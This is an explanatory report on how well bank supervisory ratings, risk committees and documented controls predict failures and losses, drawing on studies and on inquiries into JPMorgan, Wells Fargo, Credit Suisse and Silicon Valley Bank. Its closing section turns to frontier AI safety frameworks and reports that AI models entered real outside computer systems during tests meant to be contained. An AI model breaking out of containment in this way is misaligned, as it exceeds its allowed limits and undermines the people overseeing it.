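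Correia and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen bank that will fail as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that won't. Random guessing has an AUC of 50%. CAMELS ratings have an AUC of 96% for failures within a year, and they can identify around 75% of the failing banks while wrongly flagging less than 1% of the others.

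Because failures are so rare, even this accuracy leaves many false alarms. In 100,000 quarterly observations, about 290 come within a year of a failure, and the forecast catches about 218 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 99,710, that adds almost 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in five flagged observations will be followed by a failure within the year. That is accurate enough for deciding where to send examiners, but not for deciding which banks to close.

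Correia and colleagues then compared the ratings with a forecast based on each bank's published accounts, using its profits, reliance on expensive time deposits and recent loan growth. They tested each forecast on years they had not used to build it.

| AUC when failure comes | CAMELS rating | Published accounts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| In 2 to 3 years | 76% | 83% | 86% |
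| In 4 to 5 years | 66% | 78% | 79% |

The ratings predict failure slightly better at one year and clearly worse after that. They are weakest at reflecting the risk of rapid loan growth. Banks whose lending had grown fastest over the past three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than those of other banks. Few banks had ratings of 3 to 5 during the lending boom of 2000 to 2007. Growth also preceded operational losses at the large companies that Frame and colleagues studied, so examiners seem to underrate a warning sign that anyone can see in a bank's accounts. Correia and colleagues suggest that examiners may overlook the dangers of a boom, as investors do, or may hesitate to restrain a profitable bank because a mistake would be damaging and unpopular.

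Tomy (2026), an accounting professor at the University of Chicago who discussed the study at a conference, thinks predicting failure one year ahead is a weak test. An old accounting formula, the Altman Z-score, predicts corporate bankruptcy a year ahead with 95% accuracy. Tomy also says supervisors may give a bank a rating of 5 once its failure has become obvious, to protect their own reputations.

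The forecast is also partly circular, because supervisors decided when a bank closed in this period, and depositor panics very rarely did. A rating of 5 may therefore reflect the supervisors' intentions as well as the bank's condition. Correia and colleagues acknowledge this in the revised summary of *Supervising Failing Banks*, where they describe closures as decisions based on "hard information about book equity" (a bank's recorded assets minus its debts).

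### Governance, finances or inside information

Ratings could predict failure because examiners notice weak governance, read the same accounts as everyone else, or find losses that the accounts don't yet show. Beyhaghi and colleagues tried to measure how much examiners add to what was already known. They used each company's size, capital, profits and other observable facts to predict its ratings in 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. These facts explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. The researchers treated the rest as the examiner's contribution, a mixture of private information and judgement.

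However, the prediction also uses the company's previous rating, which is confidential and reflects examiners' earlier judgements. Suppose a company has excellent finances and a careless board, and examiners give it a 3 two years running. The model will predict much of the second 3 from the first, although no outsider could have predicted it from the accounts. The 70–80% figure therefore overstates how much of the ratings public information explains, and it doesn't measure how much governance explains.

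Ratings differed from the prediction by about 0.22 of a grade on average, and this gap varied somewhat as it would if it reflected examiners' private information. It was 0.027 of a grade larger when examiners visited the company and 0.033 smaller when their office was at least 50 miles away. These effects are small, which suggests that either examiners learn little from face-to-face contact or distance is a poor measure of what they know.

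Unexpected ratings also preceded changes at the companies. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, assets were 5.9% lower and capital ratios were 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. After an unexpectedly lenient rating, nonperforming loans were 0.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 1.3%. The examiners may have known something the predictions missed, but a company might also shrink because a strict examiner told it to. Some examiners were consistently tougher than others, and the effects remained after Beyhaghi and colleagues allowed for this. That makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

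Tomy objects that the unexplained part also contains random noise and anything the model left out, and that treating it as a precise measurement makes the later results look more certain than they are. Tomy recommended estimating everything in one step, and Beyhaghi and colleagues report in their May 2026 version that one-step estimates agree with their main results. That answers the objection about method, but any fact about a bank that the model left out would still look like examiner insight.

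They conclude that examiners are lenient in booms and strict after crises, but ratings were most lenient during the 2007–2009 crisis itself, at 0.28 of a grade better than the model predicted. Perhaps examiners were reluctant to downgrade banks as fast as the accounts deteriorated.

The evidence that examiners uncover hidden losses is stronger. Banks often revise accounts they have already filed, and Correia and colleagues found that the chance of a revision jumps in the month of an examination and just after it. A bank within a year of failure has a 30% chance of revising its equity downward after an examination and a 2% chance of revising it upward. Revisions after examinations account for up to half the fall in failing banks' recorded capital over their last five years.

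Correia and colleagues studied banks whose examinations alternate between state and federal agencies on a schedule the banks know in advance. Revisions were more likely after visits from federal examiners, who are stricter on average, than after state visits. This suggests that banks were not simply saving up corrections until the examiners left, because then it should not have mattered which agency came.

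So supervisors help produce the published accounts that their own ratings are compared with. When Correia and colleagues repeated the forecasts without the revisions, accuracy barely changed, with the one-year AUC falling from 93.3% to 92.9%. But they point out that banks might report much less honestly if nobody inspected them, and removing the revisions can't show how much.

Ratings and accounts also predict failure better together than the earlier table suggests. If a supervisor flags just enough banks to catch one in ten of the failures due within a year, 28% of the flagged banks go on to fail when the supervisor uses ratings alone and 30% when it uses accounts alone. The share rises to 50% when it uses both, so each must contain information that the other lacks.

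None of this shows that examiners are good at judging governance. Correia and colleagues forecast with the composite rating only, and Tomy asked which of the six components predicts best. All six get worse as failure approaches, but those for capital, assets and earnings worsen most often. In reports on banks that had already failed, examiners also emphasized bad assets and insolvency, according to *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026). Weak governance may well have led to the bad loans. But if it regularly gave an early warning, we would expect the management score to fall first, and there is no sign of that in these results.

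### What happens when supervisors look harder

Ratings can be used to identify which banks are in danger, but not whether supervision makes them safer. Supervisors spend most time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison of banks that get more and less attention would make supervision look harmful.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) gets around this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts. Supervisors in each district spend more hours on its largest banks. Suppose two similar banks each have $30 billion in assets, but one is the largest in its district and the other is only the eighth largest in its own. The first will get more attention, for a reason unrelated to how risky it is.

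Hirtle and colleagues matched such banks and found that those with more supervisory attention held less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less when their industry did badly. Their growth and profits were no lower, but Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), summarizing an earlier version of the study, reported that their stock returns were lower in proportion to the lower risk. The comparison supports a causal claim if being the biggest bank in a district has no other effect on risk, but local prominence could plausibly make a bank more cautious. The study also doesn't show what the extra supervisory hours changed, so the benefit might come from better risk management or from direct pressure to make safer loans.

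Correia and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They used the alternating schedule to study state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets during the crisis. The schedule partly determined whether the stricter federal examiners led a bank's examination soon after Lehman Brothers failed. At the end of 2007, banks expecting a federal examination and banks expecting a state one both had an average rating of about 1.58.

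The early examination then affected the bank for years. Supervisors had too few staff at the height of the crisis and concentrated on banks they had identified as troubled. Banks that had drawn the stricter examiners got worse ratings, recognised more losses and paid lower dividends. Their chance of failing in the crisis was 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%.

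This is the clearest case of the detection effect. The stricter examiners made banks admit losses sooner and closed some that would otherwise have stayed open, but they had not made the banks' loans any worse. A researcher who counted failures would therefore have concluded that strict supervision was dangerous. The FDIC, which insures deposits, loses 23 cents per dollar of a failed bank's assets on average, and it lost about 9 cents less at banks under stricter supervision. For a bank with $500 million in assets, that would reduce the loss from $115 million to $70 million. But strictly supervised banks also lent less during the crisis, including to businesses whose loans had lower default rates.

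An Italian study by Passalacqua and coauthors similarly relies on a nearly random choice of which banks to inspect. If supervisors chose banks they already suspected, finding more bad loans afterwards would not show that the inspections had any effect. Correia and colleagues report the study's main finding, that banks were more likely to reclassify loans as nonperforming after an unexpected inspection. Beyhaghi and colleagues note that the inspections also led banks to cut lending to weaker firms. Again, closer inspection raised the recorded problems and probably improved the bank.

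The effect of supervision seems to depend on its timing. Correia and colleagues cite Kandrac and Schlusche, who found that supervision can reduce risk-taking and the chance of failure when it reaches banks before they are in trouble. Once a bank has bad loans, stricter supervision mostly reveals the losses.

Granja and Leuz's study, also cited by Correia and colleagues, comes closest to examining governance itself. It uses the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a separate US agency for savings banks, which put those banks under new supervisors. Granja and Leuz found that supervision can push banks to correct deficiencies in management and lending practices, and that lending then increased. This result is more favorable to governance than any from the studies of mandated committees, but it came from supervisors who could follow up on their demands.

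### Operational losses, auditors' opinions and commercial scores

Operational losses are a better test of supervisors' opinions of governance than bank failure, because a badly run bank can have enough capital to survive. Abdymomunov and Mihov (2017), in *Operational Risk and Risk Management Quality*, studied US bank holding companies and found that those with lower supervisory ratings for risk management had higher operational losses.

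The association could run in either direction, since an examiner who has just read about a $200 million settlement is unlikely to give a good rating to the controls that allowed it. Because banks often discover misconduct years after it began, even a rating from the year before a recorded loss may already reflect early news of the misconduct.

A Turkish study, *The Impact of Bank's Internal Governance Mechanism on Operational Loss*, compared internal audit, internal control and risk management at deposit banks instead of relying on an overall opinion. It found lower material losses where these functions had adequate staff. Staffing is a more informative measure than the existence of a committee, since a bank that wants only the appearance of control has little reason to pay for adequate staff.

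Studies of auditors' opinions have a different weakness, which is that a bank's size may explain the results. A US law of 1991 required larger insured banks to report on their internal controls over financial reporting and have an auditor check the report. Jin, Kanagaretnam and coauthors (2013) found that banks that complied took less risk before the 2007–2009 crisis and were less likely to fail or get into financial trouble during it. Complying might have made them safer by forcing them to notice bad loans. But larger banks also differ from smaller ones in their borrowers, funding and supervisory attention, so a causal reading requires the researchers to have controlled for those differences. Even so, the association between externally checked control reports and fewer failures is encouraging, and it is more than the studies of committees found.

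Commercial governance ratings have the poorest record. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested ratings from several vendors against later events at US companies of all kinds, including accounting restatements, shareholder lawsuits and poor performance. The ratings predicted these outcomes weakly or not at all, far short of what the vendors claimed. Beltratti and Stulz used one of these ratings, the Corporate Governance Quotient, so their result on shareholder-friendly boards might reflect what that score measured more than the effect of good boards.

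Banks' own control self-assessments are the least tested of these judgements. Butler and Brooks (2024) argue that the financial industry's approach to operational risk is fundamentally flawed, partly because it relies on subjective ratings instead of measuring exposure. Their argument is mostly conceptual. A direct test would compare units that rated their controls "strong" five years ago with units that rated them "weak", using their losses since then, adjusted for business volume. Outside researchers don't have access to the records. The Federal Reserve's loss data come close, but they would need to be matched to the self-assessments.

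### Supervisors turn away from paperwork

US supervisors changed their priorities in 2026, and they and their critics disagree about whether documented governance predicts trouble. The OCC and FDIC issued a rule on August 27, effective November 2. In their announcement, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026), they said that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

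The rule limits when examiners can issue a Matter Requiring Attention. A bank's practice must be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation", and it must have materially harmed the bank's finances or be reasonably expected to harm them materially or cause a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. An actual violation of banking law also qualifies. Examiners can make observations about lesser concerns, but they can't treat those observations as demands. Formal enforcement against an "unsafe or unsound practice" requires future harm to be likely, not just reasonably foreseeable.

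Suppose examiners find that a profitable bank hasn't tested its interest-rate model for three years and that its risk committee never asked about it. They can require a fix only if they can argue that the lapse might well do the bank material harm. Otherwise they can only suggest one, which the bank can decline. Examiners now have to make the case that weak processes lead to later losses, a link that researchers have found hard to establish.

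In the full text of the rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC say they want examiners to spend their limited time on the problems most likely to cause failures, and directors to be free to make everyday decisions. They cite the failures of 2023, in which banks with weak finances lost their uninsured deposits, as a reason to concentrate on financial risk. One supporter of the rule complained that a high share of findings concerned nonfinancial matters and that bank employees spent more and more time on examiners' demands. The risk committee chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed would probably recognise the complaint.

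Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial risk. They also warned that banks would have an incentive to raise profits by cutting back on controls, and pointed to the 2008 crisis as proof that written regulations can't keep up with new products. The agencies answered that the critics had not demonstrated the link between weak policies and financial risk, and that it did not match "the agencies' supervisory experience". The criticism is fair, but the agencies did not publish an analysis of their experience either, even though they hold decades of findings and ratings that could test the claim.

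The same argument came up when CAMELS was revised. The FFIEC (2026), the council in which US supervisors set common examination standards, proposed the revision in May and announced the final version on December 4. The revision keeps the six components and the composite but ties them to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition. The council's chair, Michelle Bowman, said that clearer factors would help supervisors concentrate on risks that threaten a bank's safety. The council can only recommend the new system, and each agency decides whether to adopt it.

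Clifford Rossi argued in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026), before the May proposal was finalised, that it would reduce scrutiny of management quality and so hide clear signs of future problems. Basis Point Insight's *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* makes the related argument that judgements about strategy, governance and risk management let supervisors find weaknesses before they become losses or runs.

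Tarullo (2026), a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, agrees with parts of both sides in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* Tarullo points out that regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so their rules set limits on proxies such as capital, and supervisors are needed to notice when a bank follows a rule but defeats its purpose. That takes judgement about practices that may not yet have caused losses, which is what the critics want to protect. But Tarullo also argues that supervision is prone to fail even under leaders who believe in it. Senior officials can't easily see whether an individual examiner is doing good work, so they standardise the job, which discourages judgement and burdens banks with needless demands. If Tarullo is right, the agencies are right that paperwork is a problem, but a narrower test for findings may discourage examiners' judgement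 further. Tarullo also cites a report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

The research supports the agencies' view of bank failure. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses records from 1863 to 2024 and finds that failures are highly predictable from simple figures in published accounts, such as growing losses and a rising dependence on expensive funding. A supervisor who wanted to prevent failures and could check only one thing should check these figures.

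The critics have a stronger case on operational losses and hidden losses. Curti and Migueis found that open findings about operational risk help predict operational losses. Most such losses don't threaten a large bank's survival, so similar findings at banks under the OCC may now fall short of the standard unless a law was broken. That would matter to customers, who make up most of the victims. Correia and colleagues showed that accounts become accurate partly because examiners check them, so a supervisor can't rely on financial figures without also checking how they are produced.

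Neither side has cited the test that would settle whether poor management is an early warning. Among banks with healthy capital and profits, it would check whether those with a management score of 3 had more trouble over the next five years than those with a 1 or a 2. The agencies could run it on past ratings now. If they adopt the revised CAMELS, the test will become harder to run on new ratings, because the management score will depend more on the bank's finances.

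## Investigations of scandals and studies inside banks

A statistical study can show that banks with a risk committee did no better than banks without one, but it can't show what happened in the committee's meetings. Investigators can find that out by reading emails and minutes. Four such inquiries cover JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading loss, Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts, Credit Suisse's loss on the investment firm Archegos, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. At all the banks except Wells Fargo, the controls gave clear warnings months before the loss, and managers responded by disputing the measurement or loosening the limit. At Wells Fargo, the clearest warnings were in personnel records that nobody tallied.

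### JPMorgan Chase

The trades took place in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office had its own CRO and risk limits, in addition to the bank-wide CRO and the board risk committee. One limit applied to value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in 20.

In January 2012, the office's credit derivatives pushed VaR over the limits for the office and the bank. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. By the end of the month the office had switched to a new VaR model, which halved the reported figure and ended the breach. The traders kept adding to their positions. The bank later discovered that the new model relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and in May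 it went back to the old one.

Other measures still showed warning signs. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012. In late February, one risk measure showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The eventual loss was at least $6.2 billion, and US and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million.

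The board's risk committee learned too little to intervene, and even a committee of former traders could not have questioned figures it never received. According to Bank Director, Dimon told senators that the London traders' office had misinformed senior management and added, "To the extent that we were misinformed, we were misinforming them." Two of the committee's three members ran a natural history museum and a manufacturing and technology company. The third ran a family investment firm and had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. Ellul and Yerramilli's RMI would probably have counted the committee as experienced because of that third member.

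In JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank's own reviewers called the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation poor. According to *CFO* magazine, their later findings also criticised chief executive Jamie Dimon, who "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's board created a risk committee in 2011, consisting of the chairs of its other committees. The bank also had a CRO, an audit department and a unit that investigated staff misconduct. But the risk officers inside each business answered mainly to the head of that business. As a result, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the independent directors and their lawyers, the CRO depended on the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, for information about its risks, and could only try to "cajole and persuade" its head, Carrie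 Tolstedt. The RMI, on which Wells Fargo had scored highest, does not measure whether a CRO has power over the largest business.

The Community Bank set sales goals that it expected only half its regions to meet, and some staff met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The division tracked the share of new accounts that customers put money into, and should have been worried when it fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Allegations of sales misconduct rose fairly steadily from 2007 until late 2013, when a newspaper exposed the practice in Los Angeles.

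The bank did punish people. It fired the employees it caught and treated each as an isolated wrongdoer. Human resources had records of the cases but no system for combining them, and lawyers dealt with one lawsuit at a time. Auditors tested the relevant controls and largely found them effective, because they did not think it was their job to ask why so many employees were cheating. Directors therefore learned the scale of the problem very slowly:

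| Date | What directors learned |
|---|---|
| February 2014 | Sales practices are a "noteworthy risk" |
| May 2015 | The Community Bank has fired 230 people |
| May 2016 | It fired 1,327 people in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | It fired about 5,300 between January 2011 and March 2016 |

The risk committee had expressly asked for the division's total before the May 2015 meeting but did not get it. Directors learned the last figure from the bank's settlements with the authorities. The initial fine was $185 million, according to HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, and in 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. The board cut or took back more than $180 million of executives' pay.

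The directors were investigating a failure under their own oversight, so their account calls for some caution. They conceded that they should have centralised the risk function earlier, demanded more detailed plans from management and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report still ignored the board's central role. On her lawyers' advice, Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and the claim that management misinformed the board in 2015 comes from the directors themselves.

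### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse is the clearest case of managers not acting on a problem that controls had detected. Its directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the lawyers concluded in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous".

Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on the shares of a small number of companies through swaps, under which Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the shares rose and Archegos paid Credit Suisse when they fell. Archegos posted collateral, called margin, to protect the bank. In 2019 Archegos asked for better terms, and the bank cut the margin on its swaps from an average of 20% of each position to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so if the shares in a $100 million position doubled in price, the $7.5 million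 Archegos had posted would be only 3.75% of the new $200 million position.

The risk department had set two limits on what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. "Potential exposure" was limited to $20 million but was almost $530 million by August 2020. Losses in a simulated market crash were limited to $250 million but reached $828 million in July.

Staff discounted the first breach because the bank had recently changed how it calculated potential exposure, and they no longer trusted the number for any client. In response to the second breach, the traders' division persuaded the risk department to replace a scenario called "Severe Equity Crash" with a milder one called "Bad Week". Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit under the milder scenario. In January 2021 the risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating and, in the same review, recommended raising its potential exposure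 limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance for clients with that rating allowed $10 million. The department also doubled the crash limit to $500 million.

Some employees objected. One risk analyst complained in 2020 that the trading division's own risk team was "run by a salesperson learning the role". The team's new head had handled Archegos as a sales client for several years. When the analyst and his supervisor followed up, the risk team told them it was making progress.

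Credit Suisse had created a committee for this kind of client after another fund's default cost it $214 million in March 2020. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, but set no deadline for fixing anything. When it next discussed Archegos, on March 8, 2021, the firm had $20 billion in swap positions with the bank, and the next-largest client had $5 billion. The committee decided to move Archegos to a margin that would rise with risk, or to ask for another $250 million if there was no progress by mid-March.

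Two weeks earlier, the bank had sent Archegos a proposal that would have required about $1.3 billion. The rules that already covered Archegos's ordinary share trading would have required $3 billion. The head of the trading division's risk team knew the higher figure, and the lawyers found no evidence that he had shared it with the risk department. Archegos repeatedly cancelled calls about the new terms. Meanwhile, the bank returned $2.4 billion of excess collateral to Archegos.

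The head of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of March 24. Archegos defaulted two days later, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*.

This inquiry may also have been lenient toward the people at the top. The article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that US rules required a board or chief executive at the units holding the swaps to review quarterly reports on risk exposure. The lawyers did not mention this duty.

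### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 by taking deposits from technology start-ups. Most of these deposits were too large to be fully insured. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all failed in spring 2023, and all three had a separate board risk committee, according to Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023). Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022.

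The Federal Reserve (2023) investigated Silicon Valley Bank and its own supervision of the bank. It concluded that the directors and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks, and that supervisors who found weaknesses had not done enough to get them fixed. The bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds or the deposits. After failing its own liquidity stress tests, it loosened the tests' assumptions. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk.

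Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In May 2022 examiners criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit, but they did not issue a finding about interest rate risk until November. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed it. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion.

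Both sides of the 2026 dispute over supervisory findings can cite this case. Examiners criticised the bank's governance ten months before it failed, as defenders of such findings would expect. But the losses on its bonds were visible in its published accounts, and examiners criticised the board's procedures before they issued a finding on the risk that caused the failure.

### How working controls get defeated

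Several of the same things went wrong at more than one bank.

| | JPMorgan | Wells Fargo | Credit Suisse | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Breached, then raised for a time | Not the problem | Breached, then raised | Breached on and off for years |
| Change that reduced measured risk | New VaR model | None | Milder crash scenario | New assumptions about deposits |
| Problem left open | More than 330 breaches | Complaints about sales goals | Lessons of the earlier $214 million loss | 31 supervisory findings |
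| Told late or in part | Risk committee | Risk committee and full board | Group CRO and board | Board |
| Pay that rewarded the risk | Unclear | Sales incentives | Unclear | Short-term earnings |
| Weakness in CRO's role | Unit's CRO new to the job | No authority over the branches | Heard two days before default | Post vacant |

Changing the measurement is probably the hardest of these failures for a board to notice. Whoever approves a request to raise a limit can see that the bank is taking more risk than it planned. A new model looks like technical maintenance, and there is often a real argument for it. Credit Suisse's exposure figures, for example, had become unreliable, but the bank could have kept demanding collateral while it fixed the calculation. At JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, it would have been useful to ask whether the change came soon after a breach and whether it made the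 breach go away.

These changes also make a bank's records less useful for research. If two banks take the same risk, the one that rewrites its model will report fewer breaches, so a count of breaches has the same weakness as a count of recorded losses.

Wells Fargo failed in a different way. Each firing was evidence that the bank enforced its rules, so its records seemed to show discipline working. But the total of 5,300 firings was also evidence that the bank's sales goals made employees break those rules.

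### What staff see

In a study not prompted by a scandal, Elizabeth Sheedy and Barbara Griffin of Macquarie University in Sydney ran an anonymous survey of bank staff, asking about their bank's risk structures, its risk culture and their own behaviour. They define risk culture as what employees collectively believe about how much priority risk management really gets.

*Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* (Sheedy and Griffin, 2014) uses 10,730 responses from 113 business units at three large banks. *Australian and Canadian Bank Risk Culture Examined* (Causal Capital, 2015) describes a later version of the study covering 22,145 employees in 222 units at six banks. The published study, *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* (Sheedy and Griffin, 2018), covers seven Australian and Canadian banks. Their governance looked fairly similar from outside, but they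 differed significantly inside.

Staff answered on a six-point scale. The questions about culture included whether people ignored or excused policy breaches, which Sheedy and Griffin call avoidance, and whether the immediate manager set a good example. The questions about structures covered training, policies and systems, risk managers, and pay. The questions about behaviour covered whether staff bent rules to get the job done and whether they had seen colleagues manipulate controls.

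In the 2014 data, personal traits such as tolerance for risk explained 7% of the variation in bad behaviour that staff admitted to. Adding their opinions of the bank's structures raised this to 28%, and adding culture raised it to 42%. Structures seem to matter more than culture, but the split depends on which is added first, because staff who rate the policies highly tend to rate the culture highly too. When culture was added first, it explained 33% on its own, leaving at most 9 points for everything else. Including culture also shrank the link between good policies and better behaviour by about three-quarters. Sheedy and Griffin interpret this as structures working partly through culture, so that staff follow a policy when they believe their managers mean it.

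Culture varied a great deal within each bank. In one, the share of favourable scores on avoidance ranged from 33% to 89% across business units. Wells Fargo's misconduct was also concentrated in certain areas, with Los Angeles and Arizona among the worst. A single score for a whole bank, such as the RMI, can't reflect these differences.

Two other findings match what investigators found. Staff in the published study generally rated every structure as effective except pay, and in the 2014 data pay was the structure most closely linked to seeing colleagues misbehave. Senior staff also had a more positive view of the culture than junior staff did. The Australian bank regulator, APRA, found the same in a 2021 survey of 18 lenders, described in *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*. Three-quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management,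 while legal, risk and compliance staff were much less positive. At most of the lenders, low scores tended to appear in areas that supervisors had already identified as weak, which gives the surveys some outside support.

Evidence on whether culture changes behaviour is still quite weak. Employees rated their bank and their own conduct in the same survey, so someone annoyed with a manager may have rated everything badly. Response rates in the 2014 study were only 21% to 41%, and Sheedy and Griffin state that they cannot prove causation. Junior staff were also more likely to report good risk behaviour in that study, but *Risk management behaviour in banking* (Sheedy and Lubojanski, 2018) found the opposite in about 36,000 responses from ten banks. None of these studies compared a unit's survey scores with its later losses, which would be the most useful test.

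### Paper trails and control

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, has a more basic objection to documented risk governance. Outsiders can't observe whether a firm controls its risks, so they ask for evidence that an auditor can check, and firms produce policies, sign-offs, completed reviews and minutes. Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) and *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009) that this evidence can gradually replace the control it was meant to demonstrate. Staff focus on leaving an auditable record, and people feel reassured by it about risks that it does not measure.

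Credit Suisse twice reviewed whether keeping Archegos, whose predecessor had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, as a client could damage the bank's reputation. The lawyers who investigated found the first review "largely perfunctory" and the second much the same, with some of the compliance documents from 2015 attached again in 2018. Neither review led to any conditions on the client. On paper, though, the bank had reviewed and approved a risky client twice.

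Power, Simon Ashby and Tommaso Palermo later spent 18 months studying how British banks and insurers were trying to change their risk cultures. Their *Final Risk Culture Report* treats risk culture as the result of trade-offs, since too many controls can stifle worthwhile business and too much escalation can paralyse a firm. They therefore distrusted surveys that assume more risk management is always better. Sheedy and Griffin replied that firms rarely have too much risk management, because shareholders gain from risk and firms tend to relax it when times are good.

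The best reply to Power's main objection is that nobody could have established what went wrong without these records. The Credit Suisse inquiry drew on more than 10 million documents, including the limits, the weekly breaches and the minutes of a committee that set no deadline. Wells Fargo's directors could learn that the bank had fired 5,300 people only because somebody had recorded each case. Records can also help before a loss. Credit Suisse's junior risk staff used the breach figures to argue for more margin, and Wells Fargo's board could have obtained the total number of firings in 2015 if it had insisted.

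Power's objection applies more to records of procedures, such as completed reviews and approved policies, because staff can follow a procedure without controlling anything. Records of events, such as limit breaches, losses and dismissals, are harder to produce for show. Curti and Migueis's data fit this distinction, since banks' loss records predicted later losses far better than the RMI did. But event records reduce risk only if somebody with authority has to respond to them. Credit Suisse's old system lacked strict time limits for fixing breaches, and the bank added them after Archegos.

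### The banks nobody investigated

Governments and boards investigated these four banks because something had gone badly wrong. There are no comparable reports on banks that tolerated breaches for a year and lost nothing, so we can't infer from these cases how often the same behaviour ends in disaster.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 banks sometimes raise a limit after a breach, that this has no effect on scandals, and that four of the 100 suffer a scandal by chance. The probability that all four had raised a limit is about 65%. In that case, investigators would find the same failing at every bank they examined, and it would look like the cause. Hindsight also makes warnings look more obvious. Archegos was only one of the names on Credit Suisse's list of clients that had breached their exposure limits, but after it defaulted, its place on the list looked like an obvious warning.

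Several banks had Archegos as a client, which allows the closest thing to a fair comparison. BDO's *Credit Suisse and the Archegos collapse* credits the other banks' risk systems with letting them respond in time, and quotes the chief executive of Goldman Sachs praising his bank's "prompt action". This is weak evidence that better controls limited the loss, because Nomura lost billions too and Goldman's chief executive is not a neutral judge of his own bank. No published inquiry compares the banks' limits, breaches and committee minutes, so it is unclear whether Goldman had stricter limits or just sold first.

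Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings can be compared with those of similar banks, which had about ten each and mostly survived. An unusually long list may therefore be a warning sign, although one failure can't establish that.

A proper study would match each failed bank with several similar banks that did not fail. Reviewers would read the same kinds of files, which supervisors have, for each bank without knowing which had failed. Even then, some banks with poor controls would count as successes because they had been lucky so far. Sheedy and Griffin note that it can take decades to tell good risk management from luck.

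## What frontier AI developers document and what has gone wrong

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real outside computer systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. All four companies had published frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models or training runs for safety reasons that year. These events are AI's closest equivalent to banks' loss records, but they are too few, and there is too little to compare them with, to tell whether frameworks reduce failures.

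### From test result to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow step by step. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each danger has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help.

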